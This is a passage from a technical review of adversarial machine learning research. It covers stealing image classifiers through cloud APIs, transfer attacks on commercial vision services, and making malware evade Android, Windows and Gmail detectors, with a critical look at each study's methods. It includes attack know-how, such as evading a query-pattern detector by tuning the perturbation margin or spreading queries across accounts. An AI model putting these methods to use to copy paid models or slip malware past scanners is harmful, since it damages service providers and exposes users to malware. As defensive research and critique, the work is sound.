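Tramèr and colleagues copied their two-class models with 41 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the target on every test input. They also copied a classifier for the ten digits, which they had trained on Amazon under their own account. This took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents. The images had only 64 features each.

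The method depends on the model returning probabilities. When the two-class models returned only labels, the researchers trained each copy on points near its own decision boundary. This took 827 queries on average, about 20 times as many as with probabilities, for over 99% agreement. The number of queries also grows with the number of parameters. A network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries to copy with 99.96% agreement on test data, so the method is impractical against photograph classifiers with millions of parameters.

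### Natural photographs as queries

To copy larger networks, researchers went back to training substitutes, but changed the queries they sent and the network they started from. In 2019, Orekondy and others introduced one such attack, Knockoff Nets. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) describes the Knockoff Nets attacker as someone who doesn't know the target's training data, its purpose or what its labels mean. The attacker sends the target photographs from ImageNet, records the full list of probabilities it returns for each, and trains a publicly available pretrained network to reproduce them.

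The photographs don't have to show the target's subject, because a bird classifier's probabilities for a picture of a car still carry information about the classifier. According to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the attack worked even when the copy had a different architecture from the target, as long as both networks had started from pretrained ones. The aim was to copy the target's behavior, not to make adversarial examples.

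### Adversarial queries against five companies

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *CloudLeak*, combined pretrained networks with adversarial queries. The attacker alters a small set of images from the target's domain until the current substitute misclassifies them. He then gets labels for the altered images from the target, retrains the substitute's last layers on these labels, and repeats the process with new images. Because the altered images lie close to the substitute's boundary, the target's labels show where the two models' boundaries differ.

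FeatureFool, their own method of altering images, uses a second picture from another class as a guide. It changes the first picture until the network's internal features for the altered version resemble the guide's more than the original's. A margin M controls how far the change goes.

The table shows their results at the largest query budget they report for each service. The last two columns compare copies trained on unaltered images with copies trained on altered ones.

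| Service and task | Queries | Cost | Target's accuracy | Copy, unaltered images | Copy, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.93% | 70.03% | 76.05% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.69% | 79.22% | 88.14% |
| Google, flowers | 2,550 | Not stated | 89.22% | 60.10% | 88.14% |
| IBM, faces | 3,320 | Not stated | 84.94% | Not stated | 83.73% |
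| Face++, emotions | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.10% | 58.10% | 70.76% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.10% | 76.10% | 91.60% |

The Face++ and Clarifai models were the companies' own products, while the researchers had trained the other four targets through the services. An attacker could therefore get a network about as accurate as a commercial one for a few dollars at most. FeatureFool was only partly responsible for these results, since queries made with Carlini and Wagner's attack did slightly better on Microsoft's flower model and on Face++.

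All these figures measure accuracy. Yu and colleagues give no figures for how often the copies agreed with their targets, or how often adversarial examples made on the finished copies fooled the services. The Clarifai copy could have disagreed with its target on up to 16% of the test images, since the two were wrong on 7.9% and 8.4%.

The targets' answers may also have contributed less than the table suggests. The attacker's photographs for Face++ came from a collection already sorted by emotion, and those for Clarifai from a set already divided into safe and offensive pictures. He could have trained the same pretrained network on those labels without querying either service. The study doesn't include this baseline, so it doesn't show how much the queries helped. The results for unaltered images are also hard to reconcile. The copy of Microsoft's model did 19 points better than the copy of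 Google's, although the two targets were about equally accurate and the attacks used the same flower collection, number of queries and type of network.

Papernot and colleagues' older query method did well in the same study, reaching 81.76% accuracy on Microsoft's flower task after 2,550 queries. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes such methods as limited to small datasets. Using a pretrained substitute seems to remove much of that limit.

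### Generated images

An attacker with no suitable images can generate them. In *DaST* (2020), Zhou and others trained a generator together with the substitute. *Back in Black* explains that the generator is trained to produce images that the target divides evenly among its labels, so that the substitute learns about each class. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, targeted attacks made with these substitutes outperformed the baselines.

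Doing without real data can be expensive. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that MAZE and DFME, two other attacks that use generated data, need millions of queries where Knockoff Nets needs thousands. At the $1 to $3 per 1,000 queries that Yu and colleagues paid Microsoft, each million would cost $1,000 to $3,000. A determined thief could afford that, but a provider would more easily notice so many strange images.

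### Detecting the queries

*PRADA* (2018), by Juuti and others, describes a detector for such query patterns. The detector measures how far each new query lies from earlier ones and checks whether these distances follow a normal distribution, as they tend to for ordinary customers. An attacker who makes each image by changing an older one by a fixed amount produces many nearly equal distances. The detector raises an alarm when the fit falls below a threshold δ, so a higher δ makes it stricter. Juuti and others reported that it detected all earlier extraction attacks without false alarms.

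Yu and colleagues tested it against their own queries. The table shows how many queries the attacker made before an alarm.

| Target and threshold | Carlini and Wagner's attack | FeatureFool, large margin | FeatureFool, small margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, δ = 0.92 | No alarm | No alarm | 130 |
| Traffic signs, δ = 0.97 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Flowers, δ = 0.87 | No alarm | No alarm | 140 |
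| Flowers, δ = 0.90 | 340 | 350 | 130 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that an attacker can easily evade the detector by choosing the margin, but the stricter settings caught every attack within 350 queries, long before the attacker reached the 2,000 or so needed. Those settings are hard for a provider to use, because false alarms rose to as much as 93% as the threshold for flowers was raised to 0.94.

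The design has two other weaknesses. No alarm in these tests came before the 110th query, so an attacker who spread 2,550 queries over 24 accounts might never have triggered one. An attacker who sends unrelated natural photographs, as in Knockoff Nets, also doesn't create the telltale distances.

### Transfer attacks on four platforms

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, measured how often transferred adversarial examples fool four live services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's Rekognition, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun. They trained their surrogates on ten ImageNet classes with about 500 pictures each, in some cases starting from pretrained networks, and did not use the platforms' answers. They combined different surrogates with nine attacks to get 180 settings, and applied each to the same 200 photographs.

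The platforms return several labels per picture, and their vocabularies differ from ImageNet's. Mao and colleagues therefore listed by hand which labels were acceptable for each class, and counted an error if none of them appeared with enough confidence. The table shows the average over all settings with ResNet surrogates and the result of a separate test with random noise.

| Platform | Errors, average setting | Surrogate's wrong label returned | Errors, selected noise |
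|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The choice of attack mattered more than the choice of surrogate. Averaged over the four platforms, the raw error rate was about 21% for FGSM, 14% for its ten-step version, and 9% for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation. The attacks could change every pixel by up to a tenth of its full range, enough to leave some visible noise.

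Mao and colleagues compared their results with what earlier laboratory studies had reported:

| Laboratory finding | On the platforms |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks transfer better than iterative ones | Confirmed |
| Targeted examples almost never transfer | Some did |
| Simpler surrogates work better | No consistent advantage |
| VGG networks are the best surrogates | No best architecture |
| A larger L∞ budget improves transfer | The L2 norm predicted success much better |
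| A larger margin κ between logits improves transfer | Often no improvement |

Some of these contradictions are weaker than they look. Demontis and colleagues varied model complexity mainly through regularisation, while Mao and colleagues varied the number of layers, so the two studies tested different claims. On a local target, Mao and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that larger input gradients go with better transfer.

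The evidence on targeted examples is also weak. Mao and colleagues used whatever wrong label the surrogate gave as the target, and counted a success if the platform returned that label, even alongside the right one. With ten classes and several labels per answer, some matches will be accidental, and the researchers didn't estimate how many.

The result for the margin κ is more convincing. Raising κ from 60 to 200 did not improve transfer to Amazon's service for one of the surrogates. The gap between the surrogate's probabilities predicted success better than the gap between its logits. The scale of the logits varies between networks, so κ values may not be comparable across surrogates.

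In the noise test, Mao and colleagues randomly moved every pixel up or down by 0.1, trying up to 1,000 such patterns per image until one fooled the surrogate. The success rate averaged 29% over the four platforms, compared with 21% for FGSM. They attribute the difference to the noise's large L2 norm. But FGSM also moves every pixel by 0.1, so its perturbations have about the same norm, and the norm can't explain why noise did better. Selection might explain it. If they dropped the images for which no pattern worked, the rest were probably the easiest to misclassify. Sending the platforms the same kind of noise without first testing it on a surrogate would have shown whether the surrogate helped at all.

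None of the nine attacks was designed for transfer, although attacks that use momentum to improve transfer had been available since 2017. The averages are therefore closer to what a careless attacker would achieve than to what a capable one would.

Nobody seems to have repeated either study on commercial image classifiers in 2025 or 2026. Nie and colleagues attacked commercial models that describe images in 2026, but they used public surrogates rather than copies of their targets. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets and a similar attack, but on models trained for the study.

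### The dispute over realistic attackers

Gilmer and others argued in 2018, and Apruzzese and others in 2022, that real attackers rarely need small perturbations or gradients. Someone who wants a banned picture to pass a filter needs people to recognise what it shows, but nobody will compare it with the original. The attacker can crop it, write over it, or upload versions until one gets through. Xu and colleagues evaded PDF malware detectors by trial and error, which supports this view. The noise test on the four platforms also supports it, at least on gradients.

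Attackers can now get gradients easily, since anyone can download a pretrained network and take one FGSM step. Mao and colleagues warn that even inexperienced attackers will have some success. The attack is therefore feasible, but they didn't test whether it works better than cropping an image or overlaying text on it.

A better argument for testing with small perturbations is that they measure weakness. A classifier that fails under a small limit on pixel changes also fails under any larger one, so a defender learns something from the test even if no attacker keeps to the limit. Passing the test proves less, because a classifier that withstands small pixel changes may still fail on a cropped picture.

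Companies may also have to run such tests regardless of what criminals do. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) point to the EU's AI Act and emerging security standards, which put pressure on organisations to demonstrate robustness. They propose testing a model before release with attacks from several surrogates, including some that resemble the model in their internal responses and some that don't. They call transferred attacks particularly effective in real-world scenarios, but report no experiment of their own. Researchers carried out all the attacks on commercial services described here.

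## Malware detectors since 2019

Attacks such as MalGAN altered a program's features without building a program that had the altered features. Since 2019, researchers have increasingly restricted their attacks to changes that leave the file working.

### Conditions on a valid file

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set four conditions on an attack that changes real files:

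- available transformations: the attacker uses only changes that he can make automatically, such as adding code;
- preserved semantics: the program still does what it did before, which the attacker checks with a set of tests;
- plausibility: the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it;
- robustness to preprocessing: the changes survive any cleaning before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

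They say two earlier attacks fail the last condition. A defender could remove the unused permissions that Grosse and colleagues added to Android apps, or the no-effect calls that Rosenberg and colleagues inserted into running programs.

Pierazzi and colleagues use the term side-effect features for unplanned changes like those that had upset attacks on PDFs. The code that prepares the inputs of an added function call, for example, has features of its own. If x is the original vector and δ the change the attacker computed, the detector receives

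x + δ + η

where η holds the side effects. They don't follow the gradient, so they can help or harm the attack. Take a made-up linear detector that flags any score above 0, and a malicious app that scores 2. Adding a feature with a weight of −3 should lower the score to −1. If the necessary code brings in other features with a total weight of 1.5, the score is 0.5 and the detector still flags the app. An attacker can allow for this by aiming well past the decision boundary.

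A valid attack on a file exists only if some permitted change to its feature vector fools the detector. Success is guaranteed if the attacker can also turn every permitted change into a valid file. Images come close to meeting this second requirement because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but programs usually don't meet it. MalGAN addressed only the first requirement. Failure to find a feature change that fools the detector is evidence that the file can't be used in an attack only if the limits on the vector are no stricter than those on real files. Grosse and colleagues, for example, stopped after adding 20 features, but an attacker can add more to a real app.

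Pierazzi and colleagues used about 170,000 Android apps to test an attack that copies code from benign apps into malicious ones so that the copied code never runs. The targets were a linear SVM and a hardened version that spreads its weight over more features. Every app the attack built fooled the detector it targeted, but errors in the research software kept 10.5% to 26.7% of the apps from being built. If these count as failures, the success rates are 73.3% to 89.5%. The team checked that the altered apps still started and ran, but not that every malicious function still worked. The attacker had full access to the detectors, so these rates are not evidence that the attack transfers between models.

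### From a local detector to antivirus programs

*Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) includes a transfer test on Windows files. The attack uses a genetic search to choose content from benign programs, then adds it to a malicious file where it will never run. The researchers optimised 200 malicious files against a local detector made of boosted decision trees, then uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs.

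On average, 46.6 of the 70 programs detected an original file. This fell to 40.8 when the researchers added random data to the files and to 34.5 when they used the attack, so random data alone accounted for almost half of the reduction. The programs differed widely. One detected 93.5% of the originals, 85.5% of the files with random data and 30.5% of those from the attack. Another detected 85.0%, 46.0% and 43.5%.

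The comparison doesn't isolate the value of the surrogate, because the random data took up 50 kilobytes, whereas in local tests the same attack had added roughly 350 to 1,200 kilobytes of content from benign programs. A better baseline would have added the same amount of benign content without optimising it.

### The file-type router in Gmail

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that identifies file types for Gmail. Gmail first compares an attachment with signatures of known malware, then uses Magika and other file-type classifiers to route it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. Magika doesn't decide whether a file is malicious, but its errors can send a file to a scanner that isn't designed for it.

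Google had published the Magika weights it used in production, so the attack was white-box. The researchers could fool Magika on all seven common file types they tried while keeping the files valid, and changing 13 bytes was enough in 90% of cases. They also sent one malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners had missed, and they worked around Gmail's separate rule-based checks. The test demonstrates a gap in the pipeline, but a single file isn't enough to estimate how much malware would get through.

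To test whether keeping the production weights secret would have helped, the researchers used a surrogate that differed from the target only in its random seed and the order of its training data. With 10 changed bytes, attacks through the surrogate made the target give the wrong file type 35% of the time, compared with 90% for attacks with white-box access. The tests used ten files of each of Magika's 113 types, 1,130 in total, rather than a set of malware, and probably didn't require the files to remain valid.

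Adding surrogates removed most of the protection. Even a second one helped noticeably, and with more of them the attack approached white-box effectiveness, much as ensembles had improved transfer between image classifiers. Nasr and colleagues then tried several ways to make the private model differ from the public one:

- A different architecture reduced transfer from a single surrogate, but varied ensembles recovered some of the loss.
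- Secretly changing which parts of a file the model reads also helped at first. Ensembles of up to 4,096 surrogates brought the success rate back above 90%.
- Training the public model so that its gradients pointed away from the private model's worked against one surrogate. Attackers who trained more models in the same way could largely overcome it.

The last defence follows directly from the gradient-alignment explanation of transfer, and its partial success supports that explanation beyond image classifiers. Mamede and colleagues likewise concluded from their deepfake detectors that hiding a model's details does not show that the model is robust.

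The defence that Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes at least ten. More rounds made the network much less accurate. An attacker's substitute models have different keys, so they learn from differently scrambled inputs and their gradients poorly approximate the target's. Even with 512 substitute models, an attacker needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time.

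This protection depends on the key staying secret. It also doesn't prevent direct query attacks, which did better than transfer attacks. None of the 512 surrogates was trained on the defended model's outputs, so the experiment doesn't show how well one trained that way would do.

### Transferring a policy instead of a file

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used a surrogate to learn how to alter malware, rather than to prepare finished samples. The attack trains a policy that uses an Android app's current features to choose between adding another piece of benign code and submitting the app to the detector. During training, the policy receives a large reward for evasion and a small penalty for each change and each detected submission. Against the target, the policy receives only labels and can make up to 20 queries per app.

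The experiment combined seven types of detector, three feature spaces and two training periods to produce 42 surrogates and 42 targets, or 1,764 pairs. The surrogates and targets had separate training data. The table compares the policy with ready-made samples, which the attacker alters until they fool the surrogate and then sends to the target without further changes.

| Difference between surrogate and target | Policy | Average queries | Ready-made samples |
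|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | 96.6% | 3.6 | 59.4% |
| Architecture | 87.4% | 5.8 | 44.7% |
| Feature space | 78.8% | 7.6 | 42.5% |
| Architecture, feature space and training period | 73.0% | 8.5 | 41.3% |
| All 1,764 pairs | 78.8% | 7.4 | 43.3% |

The malware detectors used different feature spaces, whereas the models in most of the image experiments all received the same pixels. A change in a feature that a detector doesn't compute can't affect its output. The losses were concentrated in pairs that involved the smallest feature space, which has 379 features; the others have 10,000 and 11,912.

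The comparison favours the policy, because it gets 20 attempts and a ready-made sample gets one. McFadden and colleagues also tested an attacker who chose at random from the same changes. With 20 queries, this attacker evaded detection 59.4% of the time over all pairs, compared with 43.3% for ready-made samples. By this measure, repeated attempts account for about 16 points of the policy's 35-point lead, and learning accounts for the other 19. The policy overtook the ready-made samples only after two or three queries, so an attacker with a single attempt would gain little from it.

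The experiments also took place in feature space. McFadden and colleagues worked out in advance which features each piece of code would add, then applied those changes to the vectors. This is much closer to modifying real files than MalGAN's method, which chose features freely, but the same code can have different side effects in different apps. The success rates also don't account for apps that fail to build, which were a substantial share in Pierazzi and colleagues' experiments.

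### Single-step and iterative attacks

In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026), FGSM transferred better than a ten-step iterative attack. The target was a random forest trained on a subset of EMBER2018, a standard collection of data on Windows programs. The subset had 9,693 programs for training and 1,195 for testing, each described by 30 summary features. The surrogate was a small neural network trained on the forest's labels.

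FGSM did better than the iterative attack at all eight perturbation budgets, with a highest success rate of 52.9% compared with 45.2%. These are raw error rates, and the forest misclassified 11.8% of the unaltered programs.

The iterative attack's perturbations had an L2 norm about 21% smaller on average than FGSM's, a difference that also complicates such comparisons on images. The smaller norm doesn't explain the whole gap in success rate. At its largest budget, 0.20, the iterative attack made changes of about the same L2 norm as FGSM at 0.15, but its success rate was almost 8 percentage points lower.

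Alevcan and colleagues blame overfitting to the surrogate, the usual explanation for image classifiers. If they are right, the iterative attack should fool the surrogate more often than FGSM does. They don't tabulate those rates, but they give each attack's success rate on the target divided by its rate on the surrogate. Dividing the target rates by these ratios gives a surrogate rate of about 66% for both attacks at every budget. That would make the iterative attack no stronger than FGSM on the surrogate, and a budget of 0.01 as effective as one of 0.20. This is implausible and contradicts their own description of a rate that rises with the budget, so the figures can't support the explanation.

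The reported significance level, p < 0.002, comes from comparing eight budgets on one pair of models trained with one random seed, so it is little evidence about other detectors. The attack also changed standardised features, including counts and yes-no flags, by arbitrary fractions, and the researchers did not rebuild any files. Their advice to prefer single-step attacks for testing detectors is therefore premature. They also did not try adding momentum, which was enough to make iterative attacks transfer better than FGSM on images.

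### Training detectors on attacks

Adversarial training is harder for malware than for images because realistic examples take longer to make. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which are faster to make, also protects against realistic attacks. In their malware experiment, altering a feature vector took 0.002 seconds on average, while altering a real file took 45 seconds.

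Training on unrealistic examples protected a detector of botnet traffic well but helped text classifiers only a little. It did not protect a malware detector from altered files, no matter how many examples were used. The malware vectors altered for training had moved in different directions from those of the altered files, and much less far. A defender therefore can't assume that robustness to changed vectors carries over to changed programs.

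McFadden and colleagues trained detectors on examples from their own attack or from Pierazzi and colleagues' greedy one, which always adds the code that looks most useful. They then ran both attacks with full access to the hardened detectors:

| Detector trained against | Success of the learned policy | Success of the greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

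Training against the learned policy protected better against both attacks, probably because it produced more varied examples. It also lowered the detectors' average F1 score, which reflects both missed malware and false alarms, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month.

Much of the protection worked only against changes that the defender had anticipated. When McFadden and colleagues trained the detectors on half of the available code pieces, the policy succeeded 8.7% of the time using that half and 91.3% using all of them. Nasr and colleagues had seen a similar limit with adversarial training on Magika, where attacks succeeded almost every time once they changed more bytes than the training had covered. Image classifiers trained against small perturbations can also fail against larger ones.

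Detectors also need regular updates because malware changes over time. McFadden and colleagues added new attack examples at each monthly update and kept attack success rates below 1% over three years. But the attacking policies in that test stayed fixed. Without monthly updates, fixed policies fooled the hardened detectors only 0.1% of the time, while policies retrained against those detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. An attacker who keeps learning could therefore probably succeed more often than the three-year test suggests.
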